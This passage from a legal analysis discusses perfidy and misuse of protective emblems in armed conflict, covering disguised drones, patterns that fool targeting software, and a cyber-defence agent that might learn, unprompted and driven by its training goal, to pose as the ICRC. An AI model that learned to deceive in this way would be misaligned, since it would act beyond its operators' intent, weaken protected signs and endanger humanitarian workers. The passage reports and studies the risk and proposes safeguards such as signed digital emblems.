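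| A pattern that only software reads as medical | Probably not | No | Yes, if the attackers intended that label |
| A false "hospital" entry in the enemy's targeting database | Only if the entry uses an emblem | No | Yes |
| Gunmen lying still to pass as wounded | No | No | Yes |
| A pattern that stops software from detecting soldiers | No | No | No, because it works as camouflage |

The third row adapts an example from Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015), in *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*. They point out that the rule on misuse covers emblems, signs and signals, not every way of claiming protection. A soldier who wears a false ICRC armband to inspect a prison camp breaks the rule, but one who merely says he is from the ICRC technically does not. They therefore question whether it would be unlawful to list a supply base as a hospital in the enemy's database, unless the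 database marks hospitals with the emblem.

Intent is also harder to prove for patterns that only software can read. An army might try many patterns against enemy drones and find one that makes them turn away. As Kwik points out, the army cannot see what label the drone's software has assigned. The software may have classified the soldiers as medics or failed to detect them. If the army does not know which, it is hard to say that it meant to betray trust in a legal protection. An army that had captured a drone and trained the pattern to produce the label "ICRC" could not claim that it did not know.

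### Disguised vehicles with nobody on board

Henderson and colleagues, all Australian military lawyers, also considered when an uncrewed vehicle might itself be a perfidious disguise. For unmarked vehicles, they suggest asking whether someone deliberately invited the enemy's confidence in a protected status or only took advantage of their failure to notice something. In December 2014 the US Navy tested a five-foot underwater drone shaped like a fish. A sailor who ignores it because he thinks it is a fish has made a mistake of fact, so the disguise is closer to camouflage. Henderson and colleagues also found no legal ban on disguising an armed drone as a bird.

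Henderson and colleagues thought the separate duty to mark military aircraft in wars between states also applied to uncrewed aircraft. But one drone then under development weighed three grams and measured ten centimetres across, so nobody could have read its markings in flight. They thought customary law might be moving towards an exception for small unarmed drones. Land vehicles don't need markings, but they must not carry false ones.

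They argue that a roughly human-shaped ground robot, by contrast, should wear its army's uniform, because an unmarked one would put civilians in danger. They offer this as a proposal, not as existing law.

Henderson and colleagues' test is useful in the convoy case because it focuses on what the attackers did. Nobody broadcasts medical codes by accident, so the deception was deliberate. But Henderson and colleagues did not say whether software can have the "confidence" that the attackers invited.

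### Could software learn to pose as the ICRC?

In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, who runs a defence technology company, argue that software could start misusing protective signs without anyone telling it to. Their example is a cyber-defence agent, a program that detects attacks on a military network and chooses how to respond. Its designers train it by trial and error to minimise successful attacks. It might learn from past data that attackers tend to spare ICRC systems, or from online text that the ICRC is legally protected. It may already be able to create decoys that resemble another organisation's network. If disguising the military network as the ICRC's reduces attacks, the agent's training goal favours doing so.

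This is a prediction. Kwik and Wiese note that such agents can invent decoy tactics their designers did not program, but report no case of an agent posing as the ICRC. An agent that learned only by trial and error would also need to practise against attackers who spare the ICRC, because otherwise the disguise would not help it. An agent that can read about the law might not need that practice.

If an agent displayed a red cross on a false website, its army would probably have broken Article 38 even if no operator had foreseen the display. The ban protects the sign, which becomes less reliable whatever the reason for the misuse. But perfidy requires someone who meant to betray the enemy's trust. It also requires harm that a purely defensive program is unlikely to cause.

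For some signs, such as the emblem for cultural property, the ban covers only deliberate misuse, although Kwik and Wiese call it absolute. If an agent copied that emblem without its operators' knowledge, they might not be in breach. It is also unclear which digital identifiers count as signs. The experts on cyber warfare disagreed about whether sending an email from a false "@icrc.org" address breaches the ban. According to Kwik and Wiese, posing as an ordinary civilian network seems to be lawful if the purpose is purely defensive.

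If the operators discover the disguise and leave it in place, the misuse becomes deliberate. If they then use it to kill, they may also have the intent that perfidy requires. White and colleagues warn that a state could falsely blame a deliberate trick on its software's learning, and that disproving the claim would probably require access to the system and knowledge of how its designers built it. They leave open how much a state must foresee when it uses software that can discover such tactics on its own.

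Kwik and Wiese recommend training agents not to imitate certain signs, domain names and internet addresses, though they acknowledge this is technically difficult. They also favour the ICRC's signed digital emblem, which an agent would be very unlikely to forge. A signed emblem would not stop an agent from putting an ordinary picture of a red cross on a website, but attackers who checked for a signature would know not to rely on the picture.
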